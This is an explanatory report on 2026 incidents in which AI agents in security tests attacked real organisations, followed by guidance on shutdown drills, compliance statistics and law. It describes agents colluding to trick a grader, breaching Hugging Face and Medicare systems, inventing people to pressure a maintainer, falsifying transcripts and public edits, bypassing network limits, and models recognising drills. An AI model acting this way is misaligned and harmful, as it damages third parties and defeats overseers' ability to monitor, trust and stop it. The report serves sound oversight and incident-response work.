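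Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible as set, and they worked together on ways to trick the program that scored them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring worked. They expected the program to check their transcripts for cheating, but OpenAI had built in no such check, so they could have passed with answers they already had.

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to one group of machines. Early on 12 July, most of the agents coordinating the attack stopped at the same moment. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

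Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a monitoring alert led OpenAI's responders to agents that were by then breaking into OpenAI's infrastructure. The responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July, compared findings with Hugging Face, and concluded that OpenAI's agents had probably carried out the attack. OpenAI (2026) made this public on 21 July.

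### Four other cases

A week later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security challenge by seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

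The agents took these actions between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, an alert about unusual traffic led AISI's staff to one of the runs, and they ended every run within an hour of the alert. That was fast, but some of the activity was about three days old by then.

Anthropic began searching its own security tests for problems on 23 July because OpenAI had found some. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs, the earliest in April. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the connection open. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed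 to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 are about one in 23,500, while AISI's figure is one in 12. This doesn't necessarily mean AISI's agents were 2,000 times as reckless, because the two figures measure different things. AISI deliberately gave every agent internet access and counted many kinds of unsanctioned action. Anthropic counted only runs that ended in a break-in, and its total includes every run in which a model might have found a connection.

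The other two cases have less public documentation. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, by the legal research institute LawAI, notes that OpenAI has admitted that its agents broke into a non-public portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The reported dates, 18 June for the access and 10 September for the notice to the Australian government, are less firmly established than those in the incident reports.

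On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool-using work with its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites.

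### How long detection and response took

The table counts days from the start of the activity in each case. It lists the June takeover of OpenAI's internal service separately from the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI detected and ended the two at different times.

| Case | Began | Operator noticed | Activity ended | Outsiders told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, internal service | 26 June | 27 June (1 day) | 5 July (9 days) | 6 July (10 days) |
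| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July (9 days) | 13 July (2 days) | 20 July (9 days) |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July (3 days) | 28 July (3 days) | Before publication |
| Anthropic, earliest break-in | April | 24 July (at least 85 days) | When the run finished | 27 July (at least 88 days) |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | Unclear | 10 September (84 days) |
| OpenAI, training run | 20 September | Unclear | OpenAI stopped the run, time unclear | By 25 September (5 days) |

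The incident with the earliest alert was one of the slowest to be stopped. OpenAI's monitoring caught the June takeover within about a day, but the activity continued for eight more days because the staff who saw the alert judged it tolerable. AISI took three times as long to notice its incident in July but acted within an hour of noticing. Judged only by how quickly the alarm was raised, OpenAI's response would rank above AISI's.

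OpenAI took nine days to recognise the Hugging Face attack, close to the median of ten days that Air and colleagues cite for companies to detect an intrusion. But that median comes from intrusions by people. At the pace of Palisade's agents, a chain of copies could pass through at least 216 generations in nine days if every attempt worked.

Anthropic's 85-day delay might have been much longer if OpenAI had kept its own, worse incident secret. Anthropic might not have searched its old runs in July, and the organisations that hadn't noticed the break-ins would have remained unaware of them. The length of the delay therefore depended partly on when OpenAI had its incident and published it.

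### What the operators had on record

OpenAI had kept many records. Wijk and colleagues worked with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning, and a copy of the message board. They tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. From this they estimated that they had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, but that the transcripts covered only a little over 90 per cent of the activity itself, because many had pieces missing.

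Even so, some of the eight facts in a good provenance record were hard to recover. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct those times. They checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI could retrieve the exact time. Many agents had also shared one login for the internal service, which is the problem of borrowed identities on a larger scale. OpenAI removed the shared login from new work after the July outage.

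Parent links would have missed most of the delegation, because OpenAI launched these agents separately and they began giving one another jobs through the message board. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work, directly or through other agents, from a single coordinating agent. To trace responsibility in a case like this, a record has to show whose instructions an agent accepted, as well as which agent started it. The packaging firm's log would need the same extra field if buyer-1 ever took orders from buyer-2.

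Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, so that the recorded action differed from the one the agent had taken. All the falsifications they found were small experiments and easy to spot. They saw no sign that agents had succeeded in editing a transcript afterwards, but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, though it may be referring to different records. Agents that thought someone would check their transcripts put serious effort into falsifying them, which supports the case for keeping a log outside the agent's reach.

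In the AISI incident, the agent falsified its record on a public site. After someone challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity there to make it look harmless. AISI could see what the agent had done because it had its own transcripts of the run, but the maintainer had only the edited page.

Reading the records was a problem in every case. The OpenAI transcripts often ran to millions of tokens each, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied for free.

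Anthropic's transcripts were good enough for it to find all three break-ins within two days of starting its search. Some of the transcripts had gone unread since April and were useful only because Anthropic had kept them.

### Which limits failed and which held

Limits on internet access failed or were missing in three different ways. OpenAI had set a limit, but its agents got around it. Anthropic mistakenly thought it had one and had told its model so. AISI had chosen not to set one because its agents needed to download tools and it wanted a realistic test. AISI says it had judged that risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit the judgement quickly enough.

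Anthropic's failure is the easiest to prevent. Someone could have checked whether the test machines could reach the internet before the first run. Anthropic lists such a check among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. The instruction about the simulation made things worse, because Claude mistook real companies for part of the exercise.

OpenAI's limits on running time and computing were generous, and some agents could work for days. The longer an agent had worked on a task, the more likely it was to join the message board. One agent with a limited budget handed its notes to another that had the same task and much more budget left, and the second agent then directed hundreds of others. An agent's work can outlast its cap this way without the agent copying itself. A family budget of the kind Zhu and Wang describe would not have covered this case, because the ledger would have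 listed the two agents as unrelated.

OpenAI could have set a fairly simple limit by ending work early on tasks that no model had ever solved. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 of these (22 per cent), yet they made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The limit would probably have stopped many of the agents before they found the board. It would also have weakened the test, since a new ability would first appear on those tasks. OpenAI could instead have kept the tasks and given agents shorter runs or closer supervision on them.

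A lack of money delayed one agent but did not stop it. In Anthropic's second incident, Mythos 5 wanted to publish a software package and needed a phone number to register for an account. It tried several ways of getting money to pay for one, and all of them failed. It then succeeded using free services, so a spending cap of zero dollars would have made no difference. The malicious package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before the package registry's security software removed it.

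Third parties' defences worked more often than the operators' did. The registry removed the package, Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, and the maintainer rejected the code. AISI notes that in several of its cases the outcome was close and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

The models' own restraint varied. Claude Opus 4.7 concluded in all four of its runs that it was probably attacking a real company, but continued. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then convinced itself that it wasn't. A newer research model stopped on its own once it realised that its target was real. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging but warns against inferring a trend from three incidents that differed in many other ways. AISI's experience with Mythos 5 came from the same week as Anthropic's review.

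### What ended the activity

The biggest drop in agent activity during the attack on Hugging Face came at around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when a large share of the agents on the message board stopped, including all 11 that the researchers had identified as the attack's main coordinators. The cause hasn't been established. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed the agents, since they hadn't discussed running out of budget at that point. It may have been a routine fault or a scheduled clean-up. Without knowing the cause, an operator can't rely on it to stop agents again.

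Hugging Face's lockout on 13 July is better understood. The company revoked the credentials, and the remaining agents found that the credentials no longer worked. One considered getting a new token but decided to wait. Another posted on the message board that this route was closed. The revocation worked without the agents' cooperation, even though Hugging Face controlled none of the machines they were running on.

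OpenAI's action on 5 July was closer to a repair. Responders fixed the weaknesses they had found and let the same kind of test resume two days later. Within hours, agents were back on the internet. The manager of the packaging firm would be taking a similar risk if she cancelled one stolen password and restarted buyer-2 with the same task.

Ending the runs also left behind material that later agents could use. On 19 July, agents from a different OpenAI model regained administrator access using what earlier agents had stored in the internal service. The next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 places where they had exchanged messages. AISI had a similar problem on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where later agents found and used accounts and instructions that one of its agents had left. AISI had to ask GitHub to help remove what remained.

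OpenAI's shutdown of the research model is the clearest argument here for independent confirmation. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using that family of models was shut down. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it found another version from the same family still available, with little traffic, and shut it down. The first report of a complete shutdown was therefore wrong for six days, even though OpenAI had good reason to be thorough and had outside security advisers. Nobody has claimed that the leftover version did anything harmful.

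Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI made a wider stop after the July incident, pausing some aspects of training. OpenAI also plans tools that would let responders halt tests across the company by type of agent, model workload or task. In June, its staff had to judge whether an alert was serious enough to justify stopping. Under the new rules, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the alert, which would make a long test somewhat like a lease.

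OpenAI adds that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team to the activity more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI chose and tuned that monitoring with the July incident in mind, so a different kind of incident would be a better test. An alert alone was also not enough in June.

### Counting incidents without a usable stop

Oren Perez's *The Law of Stop*, from September 2026, examined 1,400 AI incidents, retained 1,213, and found that roughly 80 per cent of those had no usable stop. The 187 excluded incidents can't change that figure much. If all of them had had a usable stop, about 69 per cent of the original 1,400 would still have lacked one.

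A more important limitation is that such a collection leaves out failures that a stop kept from becoming reported incidents. Suppose 10,000 AI systems go wrong, half of them have a usable stop, and a stop prevents three out of four failures from becoming a reported incident. The collection would then hold 5,000 incidents without a usable stop and 1,250 with one, so 80 per cent would lack one. Perez's figure is therefore compatible with half of all failing systems having a usable stop. It describes incidents, and operators would be wrong to apply it to AI systems in general.

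The 80 per cent figure also depends heavily on what "usable" means. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had the authority and the technical means to end the ExploitGym run but advised against doing so. In April, Anthropic could have stopped its test at any moment but didn't know that it should. A coder would record a usable stop in both cases if asking whether anyone could have stopped the systems, but in neither if asking whether anyone was in a position to stop them in time. The figure is therefore only as reliable as the rule for settling such cases and the agreement between two people who apply it separately.

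Perez found that the missing element was usually legal, but in most of the 2026 cases it was something else. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were running their own tests and needed nobody's permission to end them. They lacked knowledge of what was happening or, in June, a decision to act on it. Hugging Face fits Perez's account better, because it could lock the agents out of its own systems but had no power over the runs at OpenAI. After the lockout, the two companies took a week to work out that they were investigating the same incident.

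### Unusual tests and selective disclosure

The best-documented cases come from security tests in which people had told a model to attack something and had reduced its safeguards. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report also lists five possible contributing factors, including that nobody had told the agents what they must not do online. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and harness it uses in its products could cut a model's tendency to compromise outside infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. Anthropic likewise says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did. Both companies are assessing their own products, but it is believable that these measures reduce such behavior. The one-in-12 rate at AISI shouldn't be applied to agents that book travel or order cardboard.

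The companies also decided what to look for and what to publish. OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate and could redact anything that wasn't already public, although Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from what they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they write that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry would need to establish, among other things, whether particular training runs taught the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address it. METR expects such an inquiry to take weeks or months.

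Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* cautions that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern. By late August, according to LawAI, Meta and AISI had announced serious failures of their own. These announcements make a pattern more likely, but we can infer little from them about how often such failures happen, because a developer that never searches its old transcripts has nothing to announce and a criminal running an open-weight model has no reason to disclose failures.

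None of the published accounts of these cases describes a model that set up lasting copies of itself beyond human reach. Anthropic states that Claude did not copy itself out in any of its three incidents. The package that ran on 15 machines was an ordinary program with no model inside it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's systems throughout, so ending their runs could stop them. This is reassuring about the cases people found but less reassuring about any they missed, because a copy running on someone else's hardware would leave no further entries in its developer's logs.

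## Shutdown drills and what a passed test proves

OpenAI's first report in July that it had shut down a whole family of models was wrong for six days. A shutdown drill lets an operator discover that kind of mistake before an emergency.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that agents should have no access to an organisation's systems until they pass a shutdown test, which it calls a "stand-down drill". It also insists that agents be drilled as a team, because testing them one at a time can miss what several can do together.

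Tsipursky, who writes for broadband operators, proposes withdrawing permission halfway through a set of harmless simulated changes, while a vendor notice and a customer account update are still pending. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about defence in Eurasia Review, proposes a broader test. Military contractors would have to show what their system does when its data become unreliable, an outside service fails, an instruction conflicts with its authority, or an operator withdraws permission partway through a task. A system that completes its task only through an unauthorised workaround would fail, whatever the result.

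### A drill for the packaging firm

The packaging firm can run a drill like this cheaply. It sets up a separate cloud account, a payment card with a 20-dollar limit, and three fake suppliers whose inboxes belong to an outside auditor, so that nothing in the drill can reach a real supplier. The job's instructions call for two copies, a scheduled email and a delegated task, because all of these need to exist when the stop is issued.

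| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The manager gives buyer-0 a permission that expires at 11:00 |
| 10:02 | Buyer-0 starts buyer-1 and buyer-2 |
| 10:08 | Buyer-1 schedules an email for 10:40, accepting a fake quote |
| 10:10 | Buyer-2 hands a price comparison to another agent, sorter-1, which adds a line to a test file every ten seconds |
| 10:15 | The manager withdraws the permission without warning |
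| 10:17 | The auditor starts checking |
| 10:40 | The auditor looks for the scheduled email |
| 11:15 | The auditor closes the drill |

The manager has to withdraw the permission well before it expires at 11:00. If the auditor first checked at 11:05, the permission would have expired anyway, and nobody could tell whether the manager's order had worked. Ten-minute leases cause the same problem on a smaller scale, since they would all lapse by 10:25 without any order.

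So the firm should run more than one version of the drill. In the version above, the auditor tests the stop order before the leases can lapse. In another, the manager stops the renewals without sending an order, and every permission should end by 10:25. In a third, a short program replaces buyer-2, ignores the order and tries to send a test email every five seconds. That version shows whether the gateway blocks an agent that doesn't cooperate, without getting a real model to misbehave.

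### Pass criteria and who checks them

| Criterion | Evidence | The firm passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Time to last action | Gateway log and the fake suppliers' inboxes | Nothing arrives more than 60 seconds after the order |
| Permissions dead | The auditor tries each permission at each service | Every service refuses |
| Queue empty | The mail system's list of scheduled messages, then the inbox at 10:40 | The list is empty and no email arrives |
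| Delegated task ended | The test file | It stops growing within 60 seconds |
| Every copy accounted for | The provenance record, the cloud provider's list of machines and the identity issuer's list of agents | All three lists agree, and every agent on them has ended |

The 60-second limit is a choice, and Eurasia Review argues that no single number proves control, because an administrative recommendation leaves more time to intervene than a hazardous industrial command. If buyer-2 can send one offer a minute, a 60-second limit risks about one stray offer. The firm should also judge itself by its slowest drill rather than its average, because nineteen stops of 20 seconds and one of ten minutes average 49 seconds, which is within the limit.

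The auditor must be someone who didn't run the shutdown. Lu would protect the checking criteria and supporting records from both the agents and the software that stops them. Tsipursky wants an outside evaluator because a service provider may report that everything is healthy when it isn't.

A good auditor also tests the list. She could start a third copy without telling the manager and see whether the shutdown finds it. In some drills she should leave one process running on purpose, to learn whether her own checks would catch it.

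If evidence is missing, for example because the cloud provider's list is unavailable that morning, the result is neither a pass nor a failure. Eurasia Review calls this condition "unverified" and says the organisation should reduce the system's permissions until it can show that it has control. This seems right for an agent that spends money. In a real emergency, though, Lu notes that the checking should wait until after the stop.

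In this drill, the clock starts when the manager decides to act, but deciding can take longer than everything after it. When an agent in an OpenAI training run contacted an outside chatbot in September, monitoring detected it and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the run then failed to stop automatically as expected, which led to confusion about whether it should have stopped at all. Staff ended it by hand around two and a half hours later. Some drills should therefore begin with a fake alarm at night and measure how long a person takes to give the order to shut down.

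### How many clean drills are enough

One clean drill shows that the shutdown path can work. To say how often it fails, the firm needs many more.

Let p be the chance that a drill fails. If drills are independent, the chance of n clean ones in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

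| Clean drills, no failures | 3/n | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (too few to use) | 95% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% |

Passing 300 drills without a failure supports a failure rate below about 1 per cent, because a shutdown path that failed 1 per cent of the time would have only about a one in twenty chance of doing so. The true rate may be much lower, or zero.

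A firm that drilled once a month would need 25 years to complete 300 drills. In practice, it would automate a shorter version, run that hundreds of times in test accounts, and hold the full drill with staff a few times a year. The shorter version provides little evidence of whether staff would answer a call during a shutdown.

A single failure raises the number of drills the firm needs to support a failure rate below 1 per cent to 473. If the firm repairs the fault, it should start counting again from zero, because the earlier drills tested a path that no longer exists. Fixing the cause doesn't justify dropping only the failed drill from the count.

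### When 300 drills are worth far fewer

In experiments by Biyani and colleagues, Grok 4.6 ignored none of 300 genuine stop requests on SWE-bench Verified when it had no way to check signatures. Tests that share a task tend to have similar results, so they sensibly estimate uncertainty by resampling whole tasks. But resampling zeros can only produce zeros, so their interval for Grok runs from 0 to 0.

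If the tests were independent, the rule of three gives a more useful upper bound of 1 per cent on the failure rate. But the tests consisted of six requests on each of 50 tasks. If all six requests on a task always had the same result, Grok would have only 50 independent passes, and the bound would be about 6 per cent.

Dependence weakens the evidence more when a model can recognise a drill. If it recognises 270 out of 300 drills and always obeys in those, only the other 30 are evidence of what it does when it believes a stop is real, which puts the bound near 10 per cent. If it recognises all 300, they provide no evidence of this. The gateway refuses a dead permission in either case, so recognition mainly undermines the parts of a drill that rely on the agent's cooperation.

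Lu proposes sending monitoring data out through a one-way channel so that the monitor's findings don't reach the agent. Sending the stop request later can also make a test harder to recognize. In Biyani and colleagues' recordings of real developers, the judges' average estimate that they were reading a test fell from 0.85 for early stop requests to 0.74 for requests near the end. Biyani and colleagues also warn that fixed scenarios can leak into training data, which is a reason to keep changing the fake suppliers and the wording of the order.

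The conditions of a drill affect the result even if the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 21.6 per cent of tests when the request to stop came in the first tenth of the recording, and in 2.9 per cent when it came in the last tenth. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek V4 Pro's failure rate rose from 1.6 to 6.1 per cent between the same points. A firm that always withdrew permission at the same point could miss either pattern, so it should choose a random moment rather than "halfway". The stated reason for stopping also needs to vary. On the developers' recordings, Qwen disregarded 18.2 per cent of plain requests to stop, whereas all seven models together disregarded only 0.3 per cent of notices that the task was cancelled.

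A drill's result also depends on the number of copies, because with more copies, at least one is more likely to keep running after the shutdown. The firm therefore has to drill with as many copies as its caps allow.

The firm could also make drills part of ordinary work by stopping a random sample of real jobs before they finish, using the full shutdown path, then checking the result and restarting the jobs worth finishing. An agent would then have little by which to recognise a drill, because each drill would be a real stop. Some work would be lost, and the method is safe only after the firm has passed shutdown drills in test accounts.

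### Changes that should void an earlier pass

If buyer-2 changes its instructions at 10:05, the drill it passed the previous day tested a different agent. Eurasia Review lists a new model, an added tool, an expanded permission and a change in delegation as reasons to reassess a system before its authority grows. Lu would require another check after any change to the relevant configuration.

Taken literally, this would be unworkable for an agent that edits its own instructions every hour. It helps to separate what depends on the agent from what depends on the controls around it:

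| Change | What the firm should repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or retrained weights | The full drill |
| The agent edits its own instructions or memory | Tests of how the agent responds to a stop order |
| New tool, account or supplier portal | The full drill, with an action queued through the new route |
| Higher cap on copies, or deeper delegation | The full drill at the new size |
| New settings at the gateway, card issuer or cloud provider | The permission, queue and process checks |
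| New people on call | The night-time alarm |

The result from the third version of the drill remains valid after an instruction edit, because the program standing in for buyer-2 did not use the instructions. This is another reason to rely on outside controls, since they change less often and the firm knows when they do. The provenance record's version field can trigger the retests automatically.

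Lu would let teams reuse evidence about controls they have already tested and focus on what is new, but says that determining which findings carry over is an open research problem. The table therefore rests on judgement, and a cautious firm might run the full drill after every change except the edits.

A passed test should also expire after a while, because some changes go unrecorded. An outage can be another occasion to retest. In practices published in October, NIST and two US security agencies advise operators to confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They also recommend testing controls with both people and AI systems before deployment, but using AI systems only where a stray action couldn't harm anything critical.

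### Knight Capital and the rules for trading programs

Financial firms have dealt with runaway software for longer than AI developers have. On 1 August 2012, a fault at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders into the stock market within 45 minutes. It cost the firm more than $460 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

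City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013) reports that Knight, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, sent about four million of its own and traded more than 397 million shares. It averaged roughly 1,500 orders a second. Even a stop that took effect 35 seconds after the decision to stop would have let another 52,000 orders through. A cap of 1,000 orders for each customer order would have ended the episode after at most 212,000 orders, in less than two and a half minutes at the average rate.

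Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013) describes emails that had warned Knight of the error. They were not formal alerts but, in the regulator's view, gave the firm an opportunity to fix it. After the trouble was traced to Knight, its shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days.

The US market access rule, which took effect in 2011, already required brokers with direct access to a market to maintain controls against erroneous and duplicate orders, and against orders that exceed pre-set limits on total credit and capital, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. The US market regulator, the SEC (2013), found that Knight lacked adequate safeguards and had not properly reviewed whether its controls worked. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement of the rule.

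The European Union's rules are more explicit about stopping. Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied to algorithmic trading firms since January 2018, requires each firm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it uses. The firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. It must also assess and validate its systems every year, including a test at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months.

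Much of this applies to the packaging firm, which needs caps that the program can't raise, a name attached to every action, a shutdown that covers every outlet, and a signed yearly review. Its version of the volume test would be a drill with twice as many copies as the family has ever had. Knight's case also supports checking controls as well as having them, since the SEC's charges included Knight's failure to review its controls.

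The main difference is where the stop takes effect. Trading orders go to a limited set of venues, and each venue keeps its own list of a firm's open orders and can cancel them. Trading programs do not set up copies of themselves on other firms' machines, so a trading firm knows where its programs are. An ordinary trading program also does not recognise a drill or rewrite its instructions between drills. The packaging firm's suppliers offer no common way to withdraw an email, and if a copy has opened an account elsewhere, no venue has a list that includes it. A yearly review is also too slow for software that may change several times a day.

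Like an agent's off switch, the European kill function cannot undo what has already been done. It cancels only unfilled orders, and Knight's trouble came largely from the several billion dollars of unwanted shares it had already bought or sold.

### The risks of drilling

Drills can cause some of the harm they are supposed to prevent. IT Brew notes that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that rely on it. Restarting can also be slow. After July, OpenAI fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way for its research models to run code, but then had to decide workload by workload which could safely resume. The packaging firm should finish its drills in test accounts before it interrupts live work, and should then choose a quiet hour when a buyer is in the office ready to take over. Eurasia Review recommends practising without the AI anyway, so that nobody hesitates to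 withdraw its authority because the work would stop.

Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* warns that a quiet dashboard can create false confidence. A good drill record can do the same if the board hears about "300 clean drills" but isn't told that every one involved two copies on a weekday morning. Eurasia Review recommends reporting the configuration, workload, failure conditions and limits with each result, which would give the board a more honest account.

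An angry employee or a rival who obtained the firm's stop credentials could also halt its purchasing at will, and drills expose those credentials more often. For drills, the firm can issue separate credentials that work only in the test accounts and expire the same day. It still makes sense to let one person order a real stop, because delay can do harm, but restarting should require two people.

A drill that rewards only fast stopping could lead the firm to choose agents that, like Gemini 3.1 Pro, will stop for almost anyone. Tsipursky suggests a second test, in which the agent has to summarise a document containing an instruction disguised as company policy. The firm could plant a forged stop order in the same way, and the agent would pass by carrying on with its work.

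### What AI developers have published

No AI developer appears to have published the results of a shutdown drill. The closest is OpenAI's *Control Room*, announced on 9 November, which describes a central system that tracks the company's research workloads and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI gives 35 seconds as the maximum, but doesn't say how many stops it tested or under what load. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has released no independent results, and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many false alerts led to a stop.

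The design is sound in several respects. Every job has its own identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before it produces output for that job. Once someone has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses further requests, so the stop doesn't depend on the job's own code. The 35 seconds arise because the system stores recent authorisations to avoid checking every request afresh. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, adds that if Control Room fails, the software denies all requests, which makes the design resemble a lease.

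But ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains that a stop ends only the model's output, while the job's own code keeps running. In the packaging firm's drill, such a stop would prevent buyer-1 from writing another email, but the one it had scheduled for 10:40 could still go out, because sending it needs no further model output. OpenAI has other controls that might catch such an action, and a drill with an action already queued would show whether they do.

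The 35 seconds also exclude the time before anyone gives the order. OpenAI hopes to reduce them to zero, but that would shorten the two-and-a-half-hour September run by less than half a per cent. The slowest time from alert to last action across a stated number of unannounced drills, including failed drills, would be more informative.

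## What laws and company commitments require

No law in force appears to require OpenAI to publish such a figure or to run the drills that would produce it. Current rules mostly require AI developers to describe how they manage risk and to report serious incidents. After the July attack on Hugging Face, politicians in California and Washington proposed also requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* counted three such proposals on 23 November, none of which had become law.

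The laws, proposals and company commitments differ most on whether anyone must record what an AI system does, limit its resources or copies, and test its shutdown before an emergency. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers the developers of the most capable models. The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a bill, and California's government published recommendations on 18 November. Companies have made promises by signing an EU code of practice or through an accord at the White House.

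| Status | Text | Record actions? | Limit resources or copies? | Test shutdown beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law in force | SB 53 | No, only incident reports | No | No |
| Law in force, high-risk duties start in December 2027 | EU AI Act | Yes, automatic logs | No | Arguably, in tests before sale |
| Bill | AI Kill Switch Act | Only keeps existing data after an order | No, but the regulator must consider throttling | No |
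| Recommendation | California, November | Reports on incidents and computing use | Power to cap computing for automated AI research | Yes, with an independent check |
| Recommendation | NIST and two US security agencies, October | Yes | Network restrictions | Yes |
| Voluntary | EU code of practice | Incident reports | No, but signatories assess self-replication | No specific duty |
| Voluntary | White House accord | No specific duty reported | No specific duty reported | No specific duty reported |

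None of the binding texts covers the packaging firm, which trains no models and whose purchasing agent isn't a high-risk use in the EU's sense. If the manager keeps a log, caps the copies and runs drills, she does so because she thinks it wise. (Ordinary contract law may still hold her to Supplier K's order.)

### The EU's logs and stop button

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The supplier and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

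Article 9 of the Act requires suppliers to test a high-risk system before they sell it, and the tests must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including the one for a stop procedure. The Act doesn't mention shutdown drills, but a supplier that never tested the stop procedure would have trouble showing compliance.

A stop button on one system falls well short of a shutdown path. These articles don't cover an agent that starts copies on somebody else's machines, and an event log doesn't have to show which copy came from which. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 also delayed the duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

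Another part of the Act covers general-purpose models, the kind that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic build. The Act's preamble lists models making copies of themselves as a risk. Developers can use the code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Signatories assess the risk of losing control of a model, taking into account whether it can replicate itself. If they learn of a serious security breach in which a person or the model itself has copied out the weights, they send regulators a first report within five days. The code doesn't cap the number of copies.

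### California from SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a covered model. The bill would also have brought in outside auditors, according to the California Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it would curtail innovation, CalMatters reports.

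The words "before they began training" look more important now than they did then. OpenAI never meant to release the research model in the July attack, so a duty that begins before training would have covered it, but one that begins at product launch would not.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended more transparency. SB 53, which he signed on 29 September 2025, takes that approach. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply to developers with more than 500 million dollars in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

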